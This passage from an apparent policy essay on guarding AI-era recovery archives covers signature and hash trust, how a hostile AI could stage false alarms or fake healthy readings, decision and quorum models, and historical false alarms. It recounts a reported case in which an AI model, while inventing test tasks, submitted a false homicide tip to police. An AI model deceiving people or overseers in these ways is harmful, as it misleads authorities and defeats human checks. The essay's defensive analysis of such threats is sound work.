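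Experts also disagree about RSA. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests that AI has made no progress on the mathematical problem behind it. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Archive builders can easily follow the more cautious advice by adding a second signature before they seal a vault.

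That second signature could use ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard. Some organisations already sign software with it, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). ML-DSA relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and in November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects the attack to improve and encourages people to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so builders could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which relies only on hashes.

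Hashes have held up best. Anthropic reported speeding up attacks on SHA-1, an old hash, by a factor of less than ten, and announced no attack on SHA-2, the family that includes the widely used SHA-256. An attacker trying to deceive custodians who have a printed list of hashes would need a harmful file with the same hash as a file that somebody else had already recorded. That is much harder than creating two files with matching hashes, which researchers managed with SHA-1 in 2017. However, an attacker who supplied one of the files before the archive was sealed could have prepared such a pair, so the list should use SHA-256.

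On this evidence, custodians might rank what they have as follows:

| Evidence that a file is genuine | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|
| RSA signature, 1,024 bits or shorter | Not at all |
| P-256 or Ed25519 signature | Very little, unless the undisclosed weakness turns out to lie elsewhere |
| RSA signature, 2,048 bits or longer | As support for other evidence |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures together | Strong, if nobody has stolen the keys |
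| SHA-256 fingerprint matching a paper list from before the attack | Strongest, with no secret key to steal |

Even the last of these needs a computer to calculate the fingerprint, and a compromised computer could display the number on the list instead of the true result. Engineers should therefore calculate the fingerprint on two old, isolated machines from different makers, without entering the expected answer into either, and compare both results with the printed list by eye.

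## False alarms staged by a hostile AI

An attacker doesn't need to break into an archive if it can persuade the custodians to open it. In a staged false alarm, the attacker produces evidence of compromise to get them to do so. It may also hide real damage to keep the archive shut. A rule that guards against only one of these deceptions makes the other easier.

### What an attacker could gain

A staged alarm probably helps the attacker mainly by exposing the archive's contents and custodians. The attacker could also get the custodians to use up their clean computers, especially if the same trick works at several sites. People who panic and think every machine is compromised may switch off sound ones that a hospital needs. After a few staged alarms, custodians may also doubt a real one. The studies of natural hazards described earlier are a poor guide to how soon that would happen, because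 nobody caused those false alarms on purpose.

The opposite deception is false reassurance, in which the attacker makes compromised systems look healthy. The attacker might replay old readings, as Stuxnet did, or leave a few machines clean and steer engineers towards them. In the illustrative figures used so far, the region loses 90 from a missed opening and 10 from an unneeded one, so an attacker that only wants to do harm would gain nine times as much by hiding a real compromise as by staging a false one. Custodians are also less likely to investigate, because no alarm prompts them to.

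Suppose a rule relies on three signs that a region is compromised. For each sign, independently, the attacker has a 30% chance of faking it if the region is sound and a 30% chance of hiding it if the region is compromised.

| The archive may open on | Staged alarm succeeds | False reassurance succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All three signs | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Any one | 65.7% | 2.7% |

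A rule that requires all three signs almost eliminates staged alarms, but it lets the attacker keep the archive shut by hiding any one of them. Changing the number of required signs lowers the risk of one deception and raises the risk of the other, while making each sign harder to manipulate lowers both. If the attacker's chance of faking or hiding each sign falls from 30% to 10%, a rule requiring any two signs fails only 2.8% of the time, whether the attacker is trying to open the archive or keep it shut.

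### A game between custodians and an attacker

A small game shows why some signs are better evidence than others. Suppose the rule names one sign, which always appears when the region needs its archive and otherwise appears only if the attacker stages it. Staging the sign reduces the attacker's payoff by some amount. If the custodians open the archive when it isn't needed, the attacker gains 10 and the custodians lose 10.

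| | Custodians open when they see the sign | Custodians ignore the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The region needs the archive | No loss | Custodians lose 90 |
| No need, and the attacker stages the sign | Custodians lose 10; attacker gains 10 minus its cost | Attacker loses its cost |
| No need, and the attacker does nothing | No loss | No loss |

If the rule is public and the sign is a burst of alarms on the regional network, the attacker might lose only 1 by staging it. The attacker then has a net gain of 9 each time if custodians always open, so it will keep staging alarms. If the need is real in one month out of 1,000, nine staged alarms in the other 999 months make the sign useless. Only one sign in ten is then real, and custodians lose 9 × 10 = 90 by opening every time, the same as by ignoring all ten.

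Ignoring the sign doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker would then stop faking it, the sign would become reliable again, and the custodians would want to act on it. They could instead open the archive for slightly fewer than one sign in ten, chosen at random. The attacker's average gain would then be just under 1, less than it loses by staging the sign, so it would have no reason to stage it. But the custodians would leave the archive shut in nine real emergencies out of ten.

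Suppose an opening is worth 10 units of resources to the attacker. If staging the sign uses 5 units, the custodians can open almost half the time it appears without making a fake worthwhile, and if staging it uses more than 10, they can open every time. A sign that takes more resources to fake therefore keeps more of its value as evidence after publication. The attacker also has to believe that the custodians will stick to their rule, because the custodians will be tempted to open every time once the fakes stop.

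In 1973, the economist Michael Spence similarly argued that employers can learn about job applicants from a qualification if it is harder for less able people to get. Physical signs are often hard to fake in the same way. To make hundreds of unplugged computers in locked cupboards fail a firmware test, an AI system would need people to handle them, and each visit would risk discovery. But a sign that is hard to fake is useful only if it is also closely related to the need for the archives, and a burst water main is not.

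Custodians won't know what the attacker would gain from a false alarm or give up to stage one, and an AI that already controls most of a region's machines might fake almost anything with little effort. The model is still useful for comparing defences. Staging an alarm is worthwhile for the attacker only if the chance that it works, multiplied by the gain, is greater than what the attacker gives up, so a defence has to change at least one of these three quantities.

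### The NORAD alarm of 1979

There is no public record of anyone staging an alarm to get a recovery archive opened. The closest well-documented cases are nuclear false alarms, which were accidents.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the warning was appearing at more than one command centre, so it did not look like a local fault. But NORAD's computers were sending the same false data to all of them.

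Many accounts, including one by UPI (2019), blame the false alarm at NORAD on an officer who loaded a training tape into the wrong machine. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

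During the false alarm of November 9, 1979, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. According to Brown's account in *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), the escalation stopped because the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, received some data directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but within a minute officers there saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown reported that they had judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a brief historical note, says that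 NORAD took eight.

The sensors were a good check because they measured different things. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, while the radars track the missile itself. A fault in the computers that combine the data would not affect either type of sensor.

The same check worked in June 1980, when a faulty chip replaced zeros with twos in routine messages reporting the number of missiles. Bomber crews started their engines because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting crews. During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was told by phone that 2,200 missiles were on their way. According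 to the National Security Archive, he was a minute from calling the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since the first call came at about 3 a.m. and Hart and Goldwater put the start of the June alarm at 2:26 a.m.

Good design explains most of the outcome in 1979, but luck also helped. The sensors clearly contradicted the display because no missiles were in the air. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the result could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been more tense. Four months later, a Soviet training exercise launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that one appeared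 to be heading for the United States. If the simulation had reached the display that day, the sensors would have seemed to confirm part of it. A hostile AI could create a similar overlap by waiting for a real storm or power cut before staging its alarm.

Hart and Goldwater also noticed an air of confusion in June 1980, even after the command posts knew the data were wrong. They asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack straight after the false data. Custodians should ask the same question, because an attacker could stage a clumsy false alarm, let them expose it, and begin the real attack while they were still looking for the cause.

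After the 1979 failure, NORAD opened a separate $16 million test centre so that simulations no longer ran on the live system. Before the centre opened, a simulated target was again mistaken for a real one during a test at a radar station not yet in service, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). Custodians who hold drills similarly need to keep practice data separate from the instruments they would rely on in an emergency.

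### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which were new. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected the missiles until several minutes after launch. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

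Luck played a larger part here than in 1979. Petrov later put the chance that the attack was real at about 50%, and thought that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on as genuine. The alarm also came at a bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. His best argument depended on how few launches the system reported, so he could not have used it if the sunlight had looked like 500 missiles.

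In 1979, warning screens showed an attack of a plausible size, and looking directly at the satellite data exposed the false alarm. That check would have failed in 1983, when the satellites themselves were wrong. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because the attack seemed too small, reasoning that would not have caught the 1979 error. Custodians therefore need both independent instruments and somebody who asks whether the apparent attack makes sense, though this second check becomes weaker once an attacker knows what custodians expect a real attack to look like.

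### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026 an AI model sent the authorities a false report without being asked to, though it wasn't trying to deceive an archive custodian. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

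The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and put it at two months, though the dates are 81 days apart. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other incidents that it says had minimal real-world impact.

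The case shows that an AI system can produce written testimony with almost no effort, and that both the developer and the recipient may take weeks to notice. In the game above, a web form is a sign that takes almost no effort to imitate, which is another reason for witnesses to report in person. The case doesn't show how well a hostile AI could deceive people who were on their guard.

### Comparing the defences

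Checks that use no suspect system are the best place to start, because they make both deceptions less likely to succeed. The 1979 alarm shows that they can work in under a minute if somebody has connected the instruments in advance, but a check that requires an engineer to drive to a pumping station will take hours. These checks also require equipment and people to maintain it.

**A cooling-off period** makes custodians wait between seeing the sign and voting, so an attacker has to keep its fake going for longer. Suppose the custodians think there is a 20% chance that the alarm is real, and a fake has a 20% chance of being exposed each day, or 49% over three days. If opening the archive for a false alarm does 10 units of harm, waiting three days prevents 0.8 × 0.49 × 10 = 3.9 units on average. The wait also adds an expected harm of 0.2 times what a three-day delay would do in a real emergency,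 so it is worthwhile if the delay would do less than about 20 units of harm. The harm may be well above that if a hospital is running out of fuel. Custodians could skip the wait when lives are at risk, but an attacker that knows about the exception will try to fake the urgency as well.

**A team that argues the alarm is staged** would have, say, 24 hours to explain how an attacker could have produced each piece of evidence. The team should not also decide how to respond to the alarm. Hart and Goldwater wanted the United States to separate judging whether an attack was under way from responding to it, since both would happen under great pressure and involve different considerations. Nobody they asked disagreed, but they noted that few people had formally studied the question.

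Such a team takes skilled people away from other work. It may also make custodians too cautious, because a clever person can nearly always imagine how someone might have faked the evidence. The team should therefore be required to name a test that would give a different result if the alarm were staged. When the systems look healthy but people on the ground report trouble, the same team should argue that the healthy readings are faked.

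**Partly secret triggers** leave the attacker unsure what to imitate, but they weaken accountability. If the public can't read the whole rule, it can't tell whether custodians followed it, and custodians could cite a secret clause to justify whatever they had already decided. Secrecy also makes the rule hard for outsiders to improve, and a single custodian could leak it.

Custodians can avoid much of this by publishing the method and leaving only a random choice unknown. Suppose engineers test 12 of a region's 400 stored computers, and at least six failures count as the sign. If the list of 12 is public, the attacker can stage the sign by tampering with six machines. If the engineers draw lots on the day, the attacker must tamper with more than 180 for an even chance of success. Random selection also makes it harder to hide a real attack. An attacker that has compromised all 400 would need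 to clean up only seven machines on a public list, but more than 200 for an even chance if it can't predict the draw. The engineers should use dice or slips of paper, because a compromised computer could fix the result.

Some details may still have to stay secret, such as the location of an independent sensor. The custodians can write these on paper, add a long random number, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole note. After the emergency they publish the note itself, so anyone can check that they didn't change it. The random number stops an attacker from guessing the text and testing each guess against the fingerprint. This method only provides accountability afterwards, so it can't prevent a bad rule from doing harm. An outside auditor could read the note beforehand, but would then become another target for an attacker. On balance, the public should know the trigger condition,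 the standard of evidence and the fact that secret checks exist. Disclosing that the checks exist also helps to deter an attacker.

**Reducing what the attacker gains from a false alarm** is the only one of these defences that still works if the fake is perfect. If the first step of an opening takes place in a sealed room and reveals very little, an unneeded opening might do the custodians 0.5 units of harm instead of 10, and the attacker's gain would fall by the same amount. Staging a false alarm would then not be worthwhile, even if the attacker lost only 1 unit by imitating the sign.

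A less harmful first step also helps against false reassurance, because custodians can take it on weaker evidence. The threshold E / (E + M) drops from 10% to about 0.6% if the step prevents as much harm as a full opening, and to about 5% if it prevents only a tenth as much. However, people in a real emergency wait longer for the rest of the archive. An attacker may also still identify the custodians when they travel to the vault, so it always has at least a little to gain from staging an alarm.

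## Who may decide: one authority or many regions

An attacker who stages a false alarm only has to convince the people authorized to open an archive. If each of the ten regions can open its own, the attacker has ten groups to try, and because the archives hold the same contents, one success exposes much of what the other nine hold. If a central body decides for all ten, the attacker has only one group to try to deceive, but also needs to cut off or corrupt only that group. A third arrangement lets a region open its archive only if a second region agrees.

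### Members and legal powers

A central body would need government members, who answer to the public for the result, and engineers who can judge a rebuild test. Companies that run power, water and telephone networks know how long services can last, but they gain the most from an early opening, so they might advise without voting. Independent custodians would hold the keys so that no government could open an archive alone. Within one country, a law could let the body order a site to open or stay shut. Giving it that power across borders would require a treaty, and each country would have to accept orders about a vault on its own soil.

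If regions decide for themselves, the seven custodians at each site make the decision. They might be an official from the regional government, an engineer from a local utility, three technical experts and two independent members, such as a retired judge and a librarian. Their legal authority must remain valid when they cannot reach the capital, or they could be breaking the law by unlocking the vault. The same law should require them to tell the other regions what they have opened.

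Under the two-region rule, the local custodians vote first and a panel from another region then reviews their evidence. The panel needs engineers and independent custodians more than officials. Regions could create it through a mutual-aid agreement. American states already lend one another staff and equipment after disasters under one such agreement, the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. An archive agreement would have to go further by letting one region block another's decision.

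### The unilateralist's curse

Many landowners in Australia could have released wild rabbits in 1859, and it took only one to cause the damage. Thomas Austin released some, thinking a few would do little harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment, the action will happen more often than it should. This is true even if they all mean well and none of them is biased, because the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts.

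If each of N people independently has a chance p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If each of the ten regions has a 1% chance of wrongly opening its archive during some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

The curse is worse when the decision is harder. In one of the paper's examples, the action does harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, so each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

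Requiring every region to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most reluctant region then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If each of ten regions independently recognises a real compromise 80% of the time, all ten will do so 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so a unanimity rule would keep the archives shut in 89% of real emergencies.

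"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests three remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning, though this takes time and may not produce agreement. They can also allow for the curse in their own judgment by asking what they would believe if they were the only one in favour. In the paper's model, a person who decides alone should act on any estimate of the action's value above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations of the errors, and each of four for one above 1. Finally, people can keep their own opinion but defer to a vote, a law or an agreed decision maker. In the five-person version of the model, a majority vote performs almost as well as perfect knowledge. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although the group would then depend on one person's judgment.

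*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often apply the unilateralist's curse even to agents who already allow for their own fallibility. The objection is fair, but custodians can make the right allowance only if they know roughly how many other regions face the same choice, and after an attack they may not know this.

Another objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his colleagues with access would presumably have refused to. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their admission that history may not support more conformity. For archives, the objection matters most if an attacker has deceived or taken over the central authority, since the region that disobeys may then be the only one making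 the right decision.

The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but a region that opens its archive gets all the benefit while the other nine bear part of the harm. In the earlier example, an unneeded opening does 10 units of harm and a missed one does 90, which gives a threshold of 10%. If only 2 of the 10 units fall on the region itself, the threshold that serves its own interest drops to 2 / (2 + 90), or about 2%. Unlike better judgment, a second region's veto might solve this, because that region shares the harm and gets little of the benefit.

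### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure affects how often it rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. With two regions and the error rates above, a hierarchy opens the archives wrongly 0.01% of the time but recognises only 64% of real compromises. A polyarchy recognises 96% but opens the archives wrongly about 2% of the time.

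Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to a committee of n members that needs k approvals. If each member approves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that exactly j approve is

C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Adding this up for every j from k to n gives the chance that the committee approves.

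If a rule requires approval from two of the ten regions, the chance of opening is 100% minus the chance that fewer than two approve. If there is no real compromise, the chance that no region wants to open is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.44%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.14%. That leaves about 0.4% for two or more. If the compromise is real, the chance that no region recognises it is 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹, about 4.1 in a million. The chance that fewer than two recognise it is therefore about 4 in a million.

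| Who must agree | At least one wrongful opening | Real compromise missed |
|---|---|---|
| One central body | 1% | 20% |
| Any one of ten regions | 9.6% | 1 in 10 million |
| Any two | 0.4% | 4 in a million |
| Any three | 0.01% | 78 in a million |
| All ten | Almost never | 89% |

In this table, the central body judges evidence exactly as well as a single region. With better staff it might make fewer mistakes, but it would have to make far fewer to do as well as any two of ten independent regions.

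Requiring two approvals is not always best. Sah and Stiglitz show that the required consensus should grow as bad projects become more common or more harmful relative to good ones, and that it should also grow with the size of the committee, though more slowly than the committee does. On the figures used here, the best number of approvals for ten regions is three if, before the regions vote, the chance of a real compromise is 20%, and four if it is 1 in 1,000. If only three regions are still in contact, the best number is one at 20% and two at 1 in 1,000. A fixed number will therefore be too strict or too lax in some emergencies.

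The 4-in-a-million figure also applies only to an attack that hits all ten regions at once. If just one region needs its archive, that region has to recognise the need and get one other region to agree. With a single named partner, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With three possible partners, any one of which can approve, the chance rises to 79%, and the chance of a wrongful opening anywhere is still no more than about 0.3%. Letting the region ask all nine others instead of three adds less than one percentage point to its chance of success and gives an attacker more panels to try.

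The partner region does no work until the first region votes to open, which saves effort but makes its review start and finish later. The partner's engineers could travel when the rebuild test begins and watch it.

### When the regions share their information

All these figures assume that each region makes its own mistakes. If every region instead believes the same summary of the attack, written by one AI model, they will all be right or wrong together. The chance of a wrongful opening is then 1% and the chance of missing a real compromise is 20%, whether the rule requires approval from one region or ten. This removes the unilateralist's curse, because ten regions now behave like one, but it also means that a second region's approval adds no protection against error.

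Errors that are only partly shared between regions cause most of the same harm. If each region's chance of a wrongful decision stays at 1%, but half of that comes from a false alarm that would convince all ten, the chance of at least one wrongful decision falls from 9.6% to 5.4%, while the chance of two or more rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. The change is much larger for missed openings. If an attacker has a 5% chance of hiding the compromise from every region, the chance that fewer than two recognise it is at least 5%, roughly 12,000 times the original figure.

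This makes it harder to follow Bostrom and colleagues' advice to share evidence. A partner that reads only the first region's report is likely to repeat its mistakes. The two regions, like separate teams within one region, should compare findings only after each has written down its own. The partner's engineers should bring their own chip reader and choose which machines to test. Even then the two judgments will not be fully independent, so custodians should treat the 0.4% and the 4 in a million as best cases.

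### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a central body that has long declared emergencies for regions with their own governments. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the countries where the outbreak is happening and takes advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but does not have to follow the committee's advice.

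WHO has often faced criticism for acting late. It declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. When the emergency committee considered Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, it supported a declaration only at its fourth meeting. Members could not agree about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, and WHO declared an emergency a week later. In July 2022 members opposed a declaration on mpox by nine to six, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made one anyway.

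In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before convening the committee, which WHO (2026) said no Director-General had done before. The emergency was an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Laboratories had confirmed only ten cases, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Three days after the declaration, confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone had reached 51. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that the committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it.

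Custodians could use this approach of acting first and reviewing later for steps they can reverse. For example, one person might send engineers to a vault immediately, and a committee would review the decision two days later. The approach would work poorly for opening the archive itself, because the committee could not take back what an attacker had already learned.

In 2024, countries adopted amendments that added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". According to Think Global Health, the regulations did not define a pandemic when COVID-19 appeared, and both WHO and its members were slow to respond. PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that the new level is meant to trigger more effective international cooperation. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists spread across borders and a threat to the capacity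 of health systems among the conditions for the new level, and says the change took effect on 19 September 2025. Tedros considered the higher level in May 2026 and decided that the outbreak did not meet it. Having two levels lets WHO raise a first alarm without implying the worst, but it does not fix slowness in using the lower level, which was the subject of most of the earlier disputes.

The amendments also show the limits of central authority. They bind every member that does not object by a deadline. South Centre (2025) reports that the United States and a few other countries rejected them, mainly to protect national sovereignty. A region could likewise refuse to join a central archive authority. If its archive held the same contents as the others, opening it would still expose those contents. The founders could require regions to join before receiving the contents, but a region that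 later left would already have them.

Even members that accept the rules keep much of their power. In May 2026 WHO gave different advice to the affected countries, their neighbours and everyone else, and told the affected countries to declare emergencies under their own laws as appropriate. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, was meanwhile considering a continental declaration, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). A false or needless declaration can do serious harm through lost trade and travel, but WHO can withdraw it. WHO also had working telephones and cooperative ministers, and a virus does not try to deceive the people making the decision. WHO is therefore a better guide to how experts and politicians share a decision than to how they would make one during an AI attack.

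### The case for central control and the case for regional control

The strongest reason for central control is that the archives hold the same contents, so one region's mistake can harm all ten regions. Only a body that answers to all of them has reason to weigh the total harm. A central authority can also apply one standard of evidence everywhere, so an attacker gains nothing by looking for the region that is easiest to deceive. It can notice a pattern, such as the same odd failure in four places, that each region might dismiss as a local fault.

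Regions without central advice may also overreact. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, including some whose computers it never infected. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, note that some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not come early enough. Custodians who lack timely advice might similarly open an archive unnecessarily.

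But in the same case the centre was too slow, which shows how regional control becomes necessary. An AI attack, or the authorities' efforts to contain it, could cut communications entirely. If a central body recognises 80% of real compromises but a region has only a 50% chance of reaching it, the region will get permission in 40% of real compromises. The two-region rule also depends on communications, though a neighbour may be close enough to reach by road.

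Regional control also protects against capture. An attacker that controls a central authority could open all ten archives, or keep them shut, with one order. A government could do the same, for example keeping them shut to avoid admitting how bad the attack was. With separate regional authorities, anyone who wants to keep every archive shut has to corrupt each authority.

The damage will differ between regions. In a region where a missed opening would do 90 units of harm, custodians should open at a probability of 10%. In a region with wells, paper records and a stock of old computers, the harm might be only 10 units, and the threshold would be 50%. A central order to open everywhere would be wrong for the second region, and an order to stay shut could be disastrous for the first. Wilkinson and colleagues find a similar problem in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Concentrated authority made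 the response fast, but poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed. The seed vault on Svalbard largely avoids such conflicts because depositors can withdraw only their own seeds, but archives with identical contents cannot divide withdrawals this way.

The two-region rule looks best while regions can still reach one another. A central body could write the common standard, train the review panels and warn every region about patterns it sees, without holding a veto over any opening. Builders could enforce the rule by giving a partner region part of the key to the encrypted files, but a region that lost contact could not read them. The rule would also need a default for a region that cannot reach anyone.

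### Who would declare an AI emergency

Proposals for AI emergencies mostly leave declaring an emergency to national governments and focus on who should advise them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the United States create a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. It also recommended that the government set triggers for its emergency plans in advance and specify each agency's responsibilities.

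A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that there were still no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It asks governments to agree with AI developers on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and asks developers to write procedures for escalating an incident. Developers may notice trouble first, but they would have commercial reasons to delay. They can also be slow to recognize an incident, as in July 2026, when OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to connect it with its own models.

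Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving government AI safety institutes, most of which now test models and give advice, a formal role in crises. Governments would have emergency powers that take effect automatically under specified conditions, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Automatic powers avoid the kind of delays that have occurred at the WHO, but an attacker that knows the conditions can try to fake them. The institutes would be natural members of a central archive body. However, they depend heavily on computers and on access to AI companies, so custodians would still need experts who can work without either.

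China has gone further in making AI part of its ordinary emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidance for companies that offer generative AI sets out four severity levels and four response phases, ending with recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues still consider the preparations underdeveloped. Elsewhere, new laws mainly require companies to report incidents. California gives them 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

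Each of these arrangements needs a government that can receive reports, trust them and get its decision to the people who must act on it. After an attack severe enough to need a recovery archive, the government may be unable to do any of these. Legislators could therefore give custodians authority to open the archives once a region fails its rebuild test and a second region confirms the failure, even if no one has declared an emergency.

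## How many approvals to require

When a site's seven custodians have the authority to open their archive, the rule must set how many have to approve. A low quorum lets an attacker get the archive opened by deceiving or corrupting only a few people, but with a high one the custodians may be unable to gather enough approvals in a real emergency.

### The trade-off for seven custodians

Suppose each custodian has a 0.8 probability of being reachable in an emergency and a 0.05 probability of having been deceived or corrupted by an attacker. The binomial formula used earlier for committees of regions applies here too. Seven custodians can form 35 different groups of four, so the chance of reaching exactly four is 35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³, or 11.5%. The chance is 27.5% for exactly five, 36.7% for six and 21.0% for seven. A quorum of four can act in any of these cases, so its chance of being able to act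 is the sum, 96.7%. Repeating the calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.8 gives the chance that an attacker has enough custodians to open the archive.

| Quorum | Enough can be reached | Enough are deceived | Custodians an attacker must stop to keep it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 0.38% | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 96.7% | 0.02% | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 85.2% | 0.0006% | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 57.7% | 0.00001% | 2 |
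| 7 of 7 | 21.0% | Almost never | 1 |

Requiring four approvals instead of three makes a wrongful opening about 19 times less likely and lowers the chance of reaching enough people by only three percentage points. Requiring five instead of four lowers that chance by more than 11 points, and wrongful openings are already very rare with four. Requiring all seven would leave the archive shut in about four out of five emergencies, even if nobody had attacked the custodians.

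The figures in the middle column are also too high, because a custodian who answers the call may still misjudge the evidence. If each custodian who can be reached recognises a real need 90% of the time, the chance of getting four approvals falls to 90%, and the chance of getting five falls to 69%.

### When one event affects every custodian

These figures assume that each custodian's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of an outage that cuts the probability of reaching each custodian from 0.8 to 0.3, and a 2% chance that all seven receive and believe the same false briefing.

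| Quorum | Enough can be reached | Enough are deceived |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 93.1% | 2.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 88.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 7 | 77.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 7 | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| 7 of 7 | 18.9% | 2.0% |

The false briefing makes the chance of a wrongful opening about 100 times higher for a quorum of four, and no quorum can bring it below 2%. Bybit's approvers were in this position when they all checked the same altered page. Custodians worried about a wrongful opening should therefore get briefings from separate sources before raising the quorum.

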